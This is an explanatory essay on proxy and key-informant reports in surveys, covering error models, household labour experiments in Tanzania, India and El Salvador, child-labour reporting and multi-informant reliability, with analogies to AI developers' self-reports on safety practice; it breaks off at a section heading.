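# One respondent answering for many: proxy reports in surveys and AI companies' reports on their own safety practice

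## What a proxy report is and how its error is measured

A proxy report is an answer that one person gives to a survey question about someone else. For example, a wife might tell an interviewer how many hours her husband worked last week, or a father might say whether his student daughter is looking for a job. The person who answers is the proxy respondent. An answer that someone gives about themselves is a self-report.

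Much of what governments know about work and illness comes from proxies. In the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly US survey of employment and unemployment, one person responds for everyone in the household. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) accepts answers from another responsible adult when a household member is unavailable. In its April 2026 update on the quality of the Labour Force Survey, the ONS reported that 36.5% of responses in the last quarter of 2025 were by proxy. Martin and Geiger (2026), in *What do Labour Force Survey proxy responses tell us...?*, excluded answers carried over from an earlier quarter and found that the share was about 40% for people of working age. It was above 75% for those aged 16 to 24, so most of the survey's data on young people reflect their parents' beliefs about them.

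An organisation also needs someone to answer for it, so researchers who study firms or hospitals usually pick a key informant, chosen for his or her position or knowledge. A survey has a single-informant design if one person gives all the answers about a household or an organisation. Methodologists have long urged researchers to ask several people, but Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting Interorganizational Research Using Key Informants*, observed that studies of relations between organisations still tended to rely on one.

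AI developers now also answer questionnaires about how they keep their products safe. The questions may cover a developer's safety framework, which is its published policy for assessing and handling severe risks from its models, or its use of external evaluators, which are outside bodies that test its models or review its claims. The result is called a company self-report, but one employee or a few write it on behalf of all the others. Statisticians have spent decades studying the errors that arise in household surveys when one person answers for many. How much these errors also affect a company's answers to a safety questionnaire depends on the kind of error.

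### Why survey organisations accept proxies

Surveys use proxy reports mainly to save money. Katz, Luck and Fulton (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies*, list lower costs, fewer visits to each household and faster data collection. In their slides for a 2025 conference, *Is the rise in sickness on the UK Labour Force Survey...?*, Martin and Geiger add that proxies enlarge the sample, bring in people who are hard for interviewers to reach, and keep households from dropping out of a survey that returns to them every quarter. A survey that accepted only self-reports would lose many of these people, and those lost would not be a random selection.

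Proxy reports are supposed to be less accurate because a proxy knows less. This is plausible for some questions and not for others. Katz and colleagues describe two studies, of 21 and 14 pairs, in which the Census Bureau put the same questions to two members of a household separately. Pairs agreed most often about email and text messaging, which housemates can easily observe. They agreed less than half the time on whether one of them had looked up health records online, although guessing would produce agreement about half the time on a yes-or-no question. On questions that called for a number, such as hours of volunteering, exact agreement ranged from 21% to 30%. The samples are small, and agreement is not the same as accuracy, but it makes sense that proxies would agree more about behavior they can observe.

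Self-reports have a different weakness, which is that people like to look good. Hill (1987) argued in *Response Errors in Labor Surveys*, a working paper for the US Census Bureau, that this temptation is probably stronger when people describe themselves than when they describe a relative. He thought it might affect even reports of working hours and income. An employee who fills in a company's safety questionnaire may have both a proxy's patchy knowledge of what colleagues do and a self-respondent's wish to make a good impression.

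### The error model

Hill took his model of survey error from work that Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad published in 1961. In words:

answer = truth + reporting bias + random error

In symbols, for person *i* and respondent type *r* (self or proxy):

Aᵢᵣ = Tᵢ + Bᵣ + Eᵢᵣ

T is the true value, such as the hours a man actually worked. B is the reporting bias, a systematic difference between what a type of respondent reports and the truth. It has the subscript *r* rather than *i* because it belongs to the type of respondent. For example, if proxies on average leave out overtime, B is negative for proxies as a class. E is random error from slips and guesses that raise some answers and lower others. It averages out to zero over many answers.

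A larger survey reduces the random error E in the average answer but not the bias B. Random errors shrink because high and low ones cancel. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error left in the average of *n* answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The bias does not shrink, because every answer contains the same B. Suppose proxies understate the working week by 5 hours on average and their random errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours. The random error in the average is typically about 1 hour with 100 proxies and about 0.1 hour with 10,000. The bias makes the estimate 5 hours too low in both cases, and the larger survey is worse in one respect, because readers who see its narrow margin of error are likely to trust the wrong number more.

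Statisticians combine the two parts in the mean squared error, which for an average is B² + σ²/n, where B is the bias and σ²/n is the variance. Paying for a larger sample, *n*, reduces only the second term. *Measurement error in household surveys*, Kasprzyk's chapter in a United Nations handbook, gives the example of a survey that could have enlarged its sample while asking people to remember six months instead of four. Huang calculated in 1993 that the gain in precision would not make up for the added bias from forgetting.

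The σ/√n rule also holds only when errors are independent, which errors with a common source are not. Kasprzyk gives the example of an interviewer who slightly shifts all of their respondents' answers in the same direction. The variance of the average then grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1), where *n* is now the number of interviews per interviewer and ρ measures how much answers to the same interviewer resemble each other. Even a ρ of 0.02 raises the variance by 48% when each interviewer handles 25 people. A single informant is an extreme case of a common source. If one employee has misunderstood how the company tests its models, the misunderstanding can affect every answer on testing, and adding questions will not average it out.

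### Why a plain comparison misleads

The obvious way to measure proxy bias is to compare the average proxy answer with the average self-report. Hill's paper is mainly an argument against doing this. People who answer for themselves differ from people who have a proxy, and the difference between the two sets of people, the selection effect, gets mixed up with the difference in reporting:

gap in average answers = gap in average truths + gap in reporting bias

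Suppose interviewers call during the day and mostly find people who work shorter weeks at home. Those people work 30 hours a week and report this correctly. The people who are out work 40 hours, but their proxies report 35.

| Toy example, hours per week | Truth | Answer | Reporting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answer for themselves | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| People with a proxy | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Gap between the groups | +10 | +5 | −5 |

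Proxies understate by 5 hours, but the selection effect adds 10, so they report 5 hours more than self-respondents. An analyst who sees only the answers concludes that proxies overstate by 5 hours.

Hill found something similar in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a large Census Bureau survey. He looked at the December 1983 earnings of 3,848 working men between their mid-twenties and mid-fifties, more than half of whom had proxies answer for them. Average reported earnings were virtually identical whether the man or a proxy answered. But the men who answered for themselves had more education, which Hill estimated was worth about $100 a month, so their average should have been higher. The matching averages are therefore not good evidence that the proxies reported accurately.

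Hill therefore modelled which men answered for themselves. A man was more likely to do so if he was unmarried, if he worked fewer hours, if the interviewer came at a weekend, and above all if the other members of the household earned a lot and so were presumably out at work. Hill calculated each man's probability of answering for himself and used it to add a correction term to a standard equation that predicts earnings from education, experience and race. After the correction, self-reports were about $409 a month lower than proxy reports. Hill suggested that men might be quoting their take-home pay while their wives divided the annual salary by twelve. Selection had the opposite effect, because men who earned more than their education and experience would predict were more likely to answer for themselves. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the raw averages matched.

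The $409 difference is weak evidence. It depends on the assumption that education, experience and race affect earnings in the same way in both groups; without that assumption, Hill could not rule out a difference of zero. The difference also disappeared when he added working hours to the earnings equation. And he had no payslips to check the answers against, so even a well-established difference would not have shown him which answers were more accurate. By his estimates, proxy reports were more accurate if true average earnings were above roughly $1,900 a month, and self-reports were more accurate if they were below. The study does still show that matching averages are not evidence that the two kinds of report are equally accurate.

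Selection can also make people with proxies either healthier or sicker than people who answer for themselves, depending on when interviewers accept a proxy. In the British data that Martin and Geiger pooled for 2002 to 2024, proxies supplied 38% of the answers for people with no recorded health condition and 29% for people with one. This could be because healthy people are more often out at work or because proxies overlook illness. To separate these explanations, Martin and Geiger followed the same people from one quarter to the next, including those who had a proxy in only one of the two. They concluded that proxies do under-report some long-term conditions, but found much weaker evidence that proxies miss illness severe enough to keep someone out of work.

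American data seem to show the reverse. In *Does who responds matter?*, Beuoy and Goddard (2025) used National Health Interview Survey data from 2010 to 2018. A standard set of six questions classified 54.3% of people with a proxy as disabled, against 10.3% of self-respondents. After adjustment for age, education, employment, general health and other characteristics, the odds of being classified as disabled were still 4.48 times as high for people with a proxy. But this survey accepts a proxy only for someone physically or mentally unable to respond, which is nearly the same thing the questions measure, and statistical adjustment is unlikely to separate the two. Beuoy and Goddard call for experiments with random assignment.

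### Four checks

Researchers can address selection directly by choosing at random whether a man or his wife will answer about his work. With enough couples, the men's actual work will be about the same on average in both groups, so any gap in the answers too large to be chance must come from reporting. Researchers in Tanzania have run such an experiment. The method measures only the difference between the husbands' bias and the wives', so it doesn't establish which group answers more accurately.

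A researcher who asks several informants about the same thing can use the scatter in their answers to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between the things described. Averaging the answers also reduces random error, as a later study of wholesale distributors illustrates. In two case studies, *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* found that groups of informants, managers and non-managers alike, judged their organisation more accurately than single top managers did. But colleagues who have sat through the same briefings may all be wrong in the same way, and averaging within the organisation does not remove this shared bias.

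A record check compares answers with documents or data that someone made for another purpose. Moore (2010), in *Proxy Reports*, a paper he first presented in 1990, matched answers from the survey that Hill had used to the records of eight government benefit programmes in four states. One of them, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, paid cash to poor families. In the first round of interviews, self-respondents were wrong about it slightly more often than proxies, 1.19% of the time against 0.91%. But when the person in question did receive the benefit, self-respondents failed to report it 47% of the time and proxies 77%. Self-respondents had the higher overall error rate only because more of them received the benefit and so could fail to report it. The 77% is based on about 22 people, and across all eight programmes Moore found only weak evidence that proxies did worse. He was more struck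 by how much everybody under-reported. *An Empirical Total Survey Error Decomposition Using Data Combination* later linked three major household surveys to records of benefit payments in New York State and similarly found that measurement error was always by far the largest source of error.

Moore also insisted on checking both "yes" and "no" answers, because checking only one kind gives a distorted picture of the errors. An auditor who looks only at the safety practices a company claims to have will catch exaggeration but miss what the company left out. Records can also be wrong, and many practices inside a company have no independent record. An outside assessment can replace the missing record if the assessor gets to see enough.

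Comparison with outcomes tests whether the answers predict what they should. If hospitals report their safety practices truthfully and the practices work, hospitals that report more of them should harm fewer patients, other things being equal. A weak relationship is hard to interpret because the answers may be false, the practices may not work, or some hospitals may treat sicker patients. The comparison is even harder for AI developers because a safety framework is meant to prevent severe harms that are rare or have not yet happened, so there may be few outcomes to compare.

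## Household members answering for each other: experiments in Tanzania and India

Two national surveys of Tanzania from the same year both found that about 91% of men were in the labour force, but for women one found 89.5% and the other 82.4%. The economist Markus Goldstein quotes these figures in *Measuring work*, a World Bank post about an experiment by Elena Bardasi, Kathleen Beegle, Andrew Dillon and Pieter Serneels. They wanted to know how much labour statistics depend on the wording of the questions and on who answers them.

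### The four arms in Tanzania

Researchers drew 1,344 households at random from villages and towns in seven districts, then randomly assigned each to one of four versions of the survey (Dillon, Bardasi and colleagues, 2010, *Explaining Variation in Child Labor Statistics*).

| Households in each arm | People answer for themselves | A proxy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 336 | 336 |
| Detailed questions | 336 | 336 |

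The short version had one question about whether the person had worked in the past seven days. The detailed version had three, about work for someone outside the household, on the household's farm and in any other household business. A person counted as working if the answer to any of them was "yes". Fieldwork ran for a year from September 2007 so that harvests and dry seasons would affect all four arms about equally.

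In the proxy households, the interviewer used a printed table of random numbers to choose one member aged 15 or over as the proxy. The interviewer then chose up to two other members, aged 10 or over, for the proxy to describe. In ordinary surveys, interviewers usually accept someone who is at home and seems to know the answers, whereas a random draw may select a teenager to describe an uncle. The experiment therefore probably makes proxies look worse than they are in practice. But because neither availability nor knowledge decided who answered, the researchers could compare one kind of proxy with another without the selection effects that were a problem for Hill.

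Goldstein gives these results for proxies compared with self-reports:

| Proxy report minus self-report | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | −13 points | −8 points |
| Weekly hours | −6.9 (self-report average 31.3) | −4.2 (self-report average 24.2) |
| Earnings | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The figures for women are less certain than those for men. Goldstein apparently worked from a draft. In the abstract of their working paper, Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues (2010) report that using proxies lowered men's reported participation, but they mention only lower hours for women. The published version, *Do labor statistics depend on how and to whom the questions are asked?* (Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues, 2011), found no effect on women's statistics. The result for men appears in every version. Proxies reported substantially fewer men as working,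 mostly because they left out farm work.

The wording of the questions had a different effect, with women's participation about 7 points lower under the short version than under the detailed one and men's about the same. Many people who heard the word "work" took it to include cooking and cleaning, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) does not count as employment. Once the researchers reclassified these people as "not working", the short version recorded fewer working women than the detailed one. Its single question had picked up housework but missed some of the work on farms and in family businesses. In households that had both the short questions and a proxy, participation was about 10 points lower for both men and women.

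### Did the proxies lack knowledge?

Bardasi and colleagues concluded in the working paper that proxies' answers differed from self-respondents' because household members have imperfect information about each other. They inferred this from which proxies reported less work, reasoning that people who share less of their daily lives should know less about each other. They did not test anyone's knowledge directly.

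Age made the clearest difference. Among people younger than the sample's median age, the older the proxy was relative to the person described, the less work the proxy reported. An older proxy, such as a grandfather, may know little about what a 20-year-old does all day. There was no clear pattern for people above the median.

Male proxies reported more work for women than female proxies did, the opposite of what we would expect if men tended to dismiss women's work. Female proxies likewise reported more work for men than male proxies did. According to Goldstein, the researchers' explanation is that a proxy of the opposite sex is often the person's spouse and so gives an answer closer to the self-report. The published paper also found that the gap for men was smaller when the proxy was a spouse. The gap was smaller, too, when the proxy had some schooling, although the working paper had treated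 education as less important.

Goldstein also uses earnings to argue against deliberate concealment. Someone who wanted to keep things from the family would presumably hide money first, yet proxy reports and self-reports of income did not differ significantly. This evidence is not strong, because the study could have missed a real difference.

Age could also matter because people of different ages may define work differently. The grandfather may know that the young man minds the goats but not call it work. To distinguish this from missing knowledge, the researchers would have had to ask proxies what the person had done and, separately, whether it was work. Missing knowledge is the most plausible explanation for the Tanzanian results, but differing definitions could account for part of them.

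Biased proxy answers can still be good enough for some purposes. *Do Returns to Education Depend on How and Who You Ask?* used a survey experiment in Tanzania to estimate how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling. The estimates changed with the questionnaire but not with whether workers or their proxies answered. If proxies understate everyone's pay by the same proportion, the proportional difference between educated and uneducated workers stays the same.

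### Indian couples describing each other

To avoid selection effects, Abraham, Anjum and colleagues (2024) used a simpler design in *What did they say?*, collecting two answers about each person. In early 2020, interviewers in the Indian states of Karnataka and Rajasthan chose one man and one woman at random from each household. If the two were married to each other, each answered the same questions about themselves and their spouse. Interviewers spoke to people of their own sex, in private where possible. The pandemic stopped the fieldwork in March, so the sample is not representative of the two states, but it includes 1,134 rural couples.

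The questions were detailed, covering wage work, self-employment, helping on the family's farm or in its business, making things for sale, and apprenticeships, with a final question about any other work. People were classed as employed if they had done at least one hour of any of these in the past week. Housework and care for relatives did not count.

| | Women, own report | Women, husband's report | Men, own report | Men, wife's report |
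|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the labour force | 69.5% | 63.8% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Employed | 63.2% | 57.9% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Weekly hours, everyone | 20.2 | 17.7 | 32.3 | 32.7 |
| Weekly hours, employed only | 32.5 | 31.2 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

Husbands reported a participation rate for women nearly six percentage points lower than the women themselves reported. None of the differences for men was statistically significant. In the last row, husbands who said their wives worked reported about the same average hours as the women did, so the shortfall comes from husbands who said their wives had not worked at all.

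These averages conceal a great deal of disagreement. Abraham and colleagues also tabulate how husbands and wives classified each other, and their percentages imply roughly the following numbers of people:

| | Women, described by husbands | Men, described by wives |
|---|---|---|
| Said they worked | 717 | 872 |
| Of these, spouse disagreed | about 187 (26%) | about 139 (16%) |
| Said they did not work | 417 | 262 |
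| Of these, spouse disagreed | about 118 (28%) | about 160 (61%) |

More than a quarter of couples disagreed about whether the wife had worked, and about as many disagreed about whether the husband had. For men, the cases where only the husband said he had worked nearly balanced the cases where only the wife said he had. The averages were therefore close even though many couples' answers differed, as in Hill's earnings data.

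Abraham and colleagues first ask whether random mistakes could explain the gap. Let *A* be the share of wives who really work, and let *p* be the chance that either spouse gets it wrong. There are two ways for a wife to say "yes" and her husband "no". She may work and he is wrong, or she may not work and she is wrong:

A(1 − p)p + (1 − A)p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

If both spouses were equally prone to mistakes, the opposite disagreement, in which she says "no" and he says "yes", should be about equally common. The counts were roughly 187 and 118, so Abraham and colleagues reject random error as the only cause.

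But husbands may just be wrong more often, because they are describing someone else. Suppose that wives are wrong about their own work with probability *s* and husbands with probability *r*. The wives' average then exceeds the husbands' average by

(2A − 1)(r − s)

The six-point gap could arise from ignorance alone, without any reluctance by husbands to acknowledge their wives' work. Most wives work, so husbands who are equally likely to be wrong about a wife who works and one who doesn't will turn more workers into non-workers than the reverse. If 65% of wives work, and wives are wrong 5% of the time and husbands 25%, the gap is 0.3 (the share of wives who work minus the share who don't) × 0.2 (the difference in error rates), or 6 percentage points. The same assumptions predict about 190 wives whose work the husband leaves out and 122 whom he wrongly describes as working, very close to the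 actual counts.

The wives' answers about their husbands look less like guesswork. Of the men who said they had not worked, wives described 61% as working. Abraham and colleagues suggest that some women did not want to tell a stranger that their husbands were idle, and that some men had hidden their idleness from their wives. Women may also have reported their husbands' usual activity instead of that week's. A man's main activity over the year best predicted whether his wife overstated his work.

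### What husbands know, count as work and admit

A husband can fail to report his wife's work because he does not know about it, does not consider it work, or would rather not disclose it. Abraham and colleagues looked for signs of each reason by examining which husbands disagreed with their wives, among the 716 women who said they had worked.

How much a husband knows about his wife's work seems to affect whether he reports it. Husbands were 12 percentage points less likely to omit their wives' work when both spouses did the same kind of work. They were also 16 points less likely to omit it when the wife had mainly worked for wages over the past year than when she had mainly been outside the workforce. Omission was more likely when the spouses differed more in education. Husbands were no better at reporting the work of wives who had worked long hours that week, which fits less well, since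 long hours should be harder to overlook.

Definitions caused trouble on family farms. The survey distinguished the self-employed, who earn money directly, from contributing workers, who help on the farm or in the business without pay. Among women who called themselves self-employed, only 31% had husbands who agreed, and 35% had husbands who called them contributing workers. Yet husbands used the self-employed category more often overall. About 16% of working women put themselves in it, while husbands who said their wives worked put 26% of them there. A woman who never handles the proceeds may see herself as a helper while her husband considers the farm theirs jointly, even though both know what she does in the fields.

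A second experiment by the same researchers, in Karnataka, shows that women's own answers also depend on how work is defined. Households received either the detailed questions or one of two shorter versions. When interviewers asked a single question about the past week, 48.3% of women reported work, compared with 58.2% when they asked the detailed questions. Adjusting for differences between the groups reduced the gap from about 10 percentage points to about 7. Changing the wording therefore affected the share of women reported as working at least as much as asking husbands instead of the women themselves did.

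The evidence on norms is thinner. Men whose own mothers had been employed during their childhood were 11 points less likely to leave out their wives' work. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that such men are more comfortable with women who work. The result could equally reflect definitions, since a boy who heard his mother's farm labour described as work may still use the word that way as an adult. Their other indicator of norms, how unequally the couple shared the housework, made no difference. Abraham and colleagues group definitions and norms together and acknowledge that they cannot completely separate the two from missing knowledge.

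The three explanations call for different remedies. If husbands do not know what work their wives do, interviewers should ask the wives. If people disagree about what counts as work, a list of activities should help, whoever answers. If someone has a reason to hide the truth, neither remedy will help much unless the interviewer can ask someone else or check in person.

### El Salvador, Ethiopia and Malawi

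Contreras, Dinarte-Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps*, compared the first two remedies in El Salvador. They randomly divided 1,008 households, with 2,480 people of working age, into three groups. The control group answered a standard labour questionnaire, with proxies for people who were unavailable. In the second group, interviewers tried up to five times to reach each selected person and accepted no proxies. The third group could use proxies but first went through a list of common local activities, of the kind people in the area had mentioned in discussion groups, and marked the ones they had done that week.

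Requiring people to answer for themselves did not significantly affect the overall employment rate, and it did not change the difference between men and women. The list raised reported employment by 4 points overall and by 6.8 points among women.

Self-response did change one set of figures. It narrowed the employment gap between men aged 15 to 24 and older men by 13.9 percentage points, and by 12.3 points on a broader measure that included unpaid production for the household's own use. Young men seemed to report more work than proxies had reported for them, and older men seemed to report less. Both results were significant only at the 10% level and came from splitting the sample by sex and age, so they could easily be due to chance. But they fit the Tanzanian finding that older relatives miss young people's work, and they matter for Britain's Labour Force Survey, where proxies give most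 of the answers about the young.

Contreras and colleagues describe the new figures as more accurate, but they had no independent measure of who had worked. They also compared self-response with ordinary practice, in which many people already answer for themselves. This comparison is right for a statistics office deciding whether to change its rules, but it understates the difference between a proxy's answer and a self-report. Such an office would also have to consider cost, since repeat visits made interviews 29.6% more expensive and the list made them 13.5% more expensive, including the cost of the discussion groups.

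Results from Africa do not settle whether proxies tend to misreport men's work or women's. In *Assessing adult farm labor statistics*, Dammert and Galdo (2021) found that proxies in rural Ethiopia put men's participation in farm work 3.9 percentage points below the men's own reports, with no such difference for women. The Tanzanian experiment showed the same pattern on a larger scale, while the Indian one showed the opposite. In Malawi, proxy reports were lower than self-reports for both sexes, but that comparison used two separate surveys without random assignment.

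So statisticians can't apply one standard correction to all proxy reports. A bias measured among Indian husbands is of little use for adjusting the answers of Tanzanian wives. It may not even help with other questions in India, where husbands understated how many women worked for wages and overstated how many were self-employed.

### Parents answering for children

The Tanzanian experiment included 566 children aged 10 to 15. Dillon and colleagues found that when proxies answered instead of the children, the share reported as working was 2.3 percentage points lower for boys and 3.5 points lower for girls. Neither difference was statistically significant. Two thirds of the proxies were parents, and excluding the others did not change the result. The wording of the questions mattered far more. With the detailed questions, 70.9% of boys were reported as working, compared with 55.4% with the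 short question, and the drop for girls was similar.

The results in Peru were very different. When interviewers there asked both children and adults about the children's work, the two disagreed in 20% of cases, and the estimated national rate of child labour differed by 17.1 percentage points depending on whose answers analysts used. Whether the adults had worked as children predicted disagreement, but their attitudes to child labour did not. This seems more like a disagreement about what counts as work than an attempt to hide it.

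In Ethiopia's coffee-growing areas, Dammert found no difference between proxy reports and self-reports for boys in any season, but a sizeable one for girls. In the study of Ethiopian adults, by contrast, proxies misreported men but not women.

Dillon and colleagues chose a setting where they were fairly confident that few people disapproved of children working, so parents had little to hide. Cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire have reason to hide child labour, because admitting to it could bring legal trouble or lose them a buyer. Lichand and Wolf (2023), in *Measuring Child Labor*, surveyed primary school pupils and their parents separately in two cocoa regions. Where they could compare the answers with an outside source, 45.5% of children said they had worked on cocoa plantations in the previous month, but only 16.2% of parents reported that their children worked.

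The outside source was Enveritas, a non-profit that certifies farms. It uses satellite images to find remote plantations and visits them during the harvest, when working children are easy to see. Its interviewers can record child labour even if the parents deny it. Enveritas put the rate at 44.4%, almost exactly the rate the children had reported. It did not check the same children, so this is again a match between averages, and the pupils may differ from the children on the farms it visited. Even so, if the parents were right, the close match between the children's reports and Enveritas's estimate would be a large coincidence.

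Lichand and Wolf also had data from an experiment in which some parents received text messages that encouraged schooling and gently discouraged child labour. The messages had no effect on how many children worked according to the children, but increased the number by 55.1% according to the parents. An official who relied on the parents' reports would have concluded that the messages increased child labour. Lichand and Wolf think the messages, which avoided blaming anyone, made parents less afraid to admit to child labour that was already happening.

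A company answering a safety questionnaire about its own conduct is more like these parents than like the Indian husbands, because it usually knows that customers or regulators may act on its answers.

### Self-reports against records

Nearly all of these studies treat the self-report as correct and any difference in the proxy's answer as an error. Abraham and colleagues say they do so because they have no third source. The assumption is more reasonable for children in Côte d'Ivoire than for many adults. Abraham and colleagues cite a study from Ghana in which men whose work went against gender norms described it less reliably than their wives did. In the US Current Population Survey, proxies report lower voter turnout than self-respondents, and one proposed explanation is that people are more tempted to claim a vote for themselves than for a relative.

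Poor recall also causes errors. *Not Your Average Job*, a policy brief on another Tanzanian experiment, reports that a single interview at the end of the farming season overstated the hours each person had worked on each plot by a factor of 3.4, compared with weekly interviews during the season. Farm work varies from week to week, and people are bad at adding it up months later. Choosing a different respondent would not have corrected an error that large.

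Earnings are easier to check because tax authorities keep records. *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?*, a 2013 article in *Social Science Research*, used the same survey as Hill, the Survey of Income and Program Participation. It linked people interviewed in the 2004 panel to their own W-2 forms, on which US employers report wages, and subtracted the earnings on each person's tax record from the earnings in the survey. Unlike Hill's study, it could show which answers were closer to the truth.

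Around half of the people in the panel had a proxy for at least one month of the year, and 16% had one throughout. Only 38% of married people answered for themselves all year, compared with 75% of single people. Yet proxies caused no substantive bias in the reported earnings of married men or women. They were, however, a significant source of underreporting for single women.

The obvious reason is that a married person's proxy is usually a husband or wife, and many couples manage their money together, while a single woman's parent or housemate may never have seen her payslip. The researchers had also expected that people might undervalue women's work and so understate their pay. If that were the main cause, it should have affected reports of married women's pay as well.

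The tax records miss cash that employers never declare, and proxies were not randomly assigned. But selection is less of a problem here than it was for Hill, because each person's reported earnings are compared with their own recorded earnings.

Austrian researchers compared survey incomes with official registers in *Differences Between Household Income from Surveys and Registers*. The more proxy interviews there were in a household, the more likely the survey was to understate its income. A household's total includes the earnings of adult children and other relatives, whose finances a respondent is less likely to know than a spouse's. Households with many absent members may also have incomes that are harder to add up.

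### What proxies report well

*A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey* examined American data from 1976 to 2002. The same proxy reported a person's height and weight. Proxies and self-respondents gave the same average heights, but their answers on weight diverged over time. By 1996, the average body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, was 25.3 for people with proxies and 26.0 for people who answered for themselves. This may be because an adult's height is visible and hardly changes, while weight changes and people may not share the number. When the survey stopped using proxies for this question in 1997, the average index jumped, although Americans had probably not gained weight any faster that year.

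*Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes* found a similar divide among older and disabled Americans. Proxies were acceptable on sight and hearing and on easy questions about things they could observe. They were much less reliable on private or complicated matters and on feelings, where they tended to report more problems than patients did. Some of that difference may arise because sicker patients are more likely to need a proxy.

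Regular work is also easier for another household member to report. In the Indian data, 4.7% of working women had salaried jobs according to their own reports and 3.8% according to their husbands', a difference small enough to be due to chance. For casual farm labour, the figures were 15.6% and 10.1%. Both kinds of work are paid and easy to define, but a salaried woman leaves for the same job every morning, while a farm labourer may be hired for two days and then not again for a month.

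A proxy's answer is therefore most trustworthy when the fact is visible and stable, the question leaves little room for interpretation, and the proxy shares the relevant part of the other person's life. A wife who shares a bank account with her husband can report his salary better than his mother can. The proxy must also have no reason to distort the answer. Children picking cocoa at harvest time are easy to see, yet their parents' reports left out nearly two thirds of them.

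## Several managers describing the same firm: the study of wholesale distributors

A manager who answers for a firm may have to describe the work of hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom the manager doesn't see, while a husband who reports on his wife's work describes only one person. In 1981 the marketing researcher Lynn Phillips published *Assessing Measurement Error in Key Informant Reports*, a study of 506 wholesale distributors, companies that buy from manufacturers and sell to shops and other businesses. Marketing researchers usually relied on one manager's account of each firm. Phillips compared how informants in different positions described the same firm, to estimate how much of an answer reflected the firm and how much reflected the person who gave it.

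### Trait, position and random error

Phillips treated each answer as a sum:

answer = λ × trait + μ × position + random error

The trait is an actual characteristic of the firm, such as how formal its rules are. The position term covers whatever makes a sales manager see the firm differently from a finance manager. Random error is everything else. If all the variables have a variance of 1 and the parts are unrelated, the trait accounts for λ² of the variance in answers and position accounts for μ².

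The model separates the parts using the pattern of agreement. It attributes agreement to the trait when managers in different positions give similar answers about the same property, and if the sales managers' answers to several unrelated questions all lean the same way, it attributes that lean to their position.

*Informants in Organizational Marketing Research* (Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, 2000) summarises the study as finding that the trait often accounted for less than half of the variation. Informants' biases and random error made up the rest. Phillips thought that much of the random error arose because the questions required complex judgements that people find hard to make.

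The study also found that answers from different informants about the same property converged once the model allowed for the effects of position. The two results are compatible. Suppose λ is 0.65 for each of two managers in different positions. The trait then explains 0.65², or 42%, of the variation in each manager's answers, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. Across 506 firms, a correlation that strong is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet more than half of the variation in each manager's answers still comes from something other than the trait. Such answers may be good enough to detect a broad pattern across hundreds of firms, but they are a poor basis for judging any single firm.

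Co-workers also disagree about plain facts. Van Bruggen and colleagues surveyed organisations about their adoption of e-commerce and found that people in the same organisation gave different figures for its revenue, profit and number of employees.

Joan Phillips, in her dissertation *How informants report about interorganizational relationships*, used research on people who answer for close relatives and friends to look for the reasons. She had 109 informants at 35 manufacturing firms think aloud for about an hour while they answered questions about two companies further down their distribution chain. She wanted to know whether informants agree more when they reason the same way and use the same sources. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence that their answers are accurate, since two managers who consult the same sales report will give the same answer even when the report is wrong.

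### How many informants a firm needs

If colleagues' errors are independent, a few more informants help a great deal. Let *r* be the reliability of one informant, so that real differences between firms make up a share *r* of the variation in answers and error makes up 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* informants leaves the real differences as they were and divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

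r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.3 and five informants, this gives 1.5/2.2, or 0.68.

| Reliability of one informant | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Researchers commonly treat a reliability of 0.7 as the minimum for a usable measure. Reaching it takes three informants if each has a reliability of 0.5, six if each has 0.3, and ten if each has 0.2, which is more than most firms would agree to supply.

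### Errors that colleagues share

The formula fails when colleagues share a bias, for instance because they all have an interest in the firm's good name. Suppose each informant's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors within a firm correlate at 0.5. Each error then consists of a part that everyone in the firm shares, with a variance of 0.5, and a personal part, also with a variance of 0.5. Averaging shrinks only the personal part:

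error variance of the average = 0.5 + 0.5/k

| Informants | Error variance if errors are independent | Error variance if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

With five informants the error variance is 0.6, and adding more can never bring it below 0.5. Two informants with independent errors would do at least as well as any number of such colleagues, including the 16 whom the AI developer Anthropic questioned in a survey of its staff. The same arithmetic applies to Kasprzyk's interviewers, who each pushed all their respondents' answers in one direction.

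Shared bias also inflates estimates of reliability. Researchers estimate reliability from how closely informants agree, and they can't tell when informants agree because they share a mistake. Suppose real differences between firms have a variance of 1, and informants' errors are correlated as above. With five informants, real differences make up 1/1.6, or about 63%, of the variation in the averages. But the researcher counts the shared error as a real difference between firms and calculates a reliability of 1.5/1.6, or 0.94. Adding more informants moves the calculated figure towards 1, but the share from real differences never rises above two thirds.

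The same applies to the split among the wholesale distributors. A mistaken belief shared by everyone at a firm would have been counted as part of the trait, because it makes people in different positions agree. The trait's share, already often below half, is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### One manager on a firm's personnel practices

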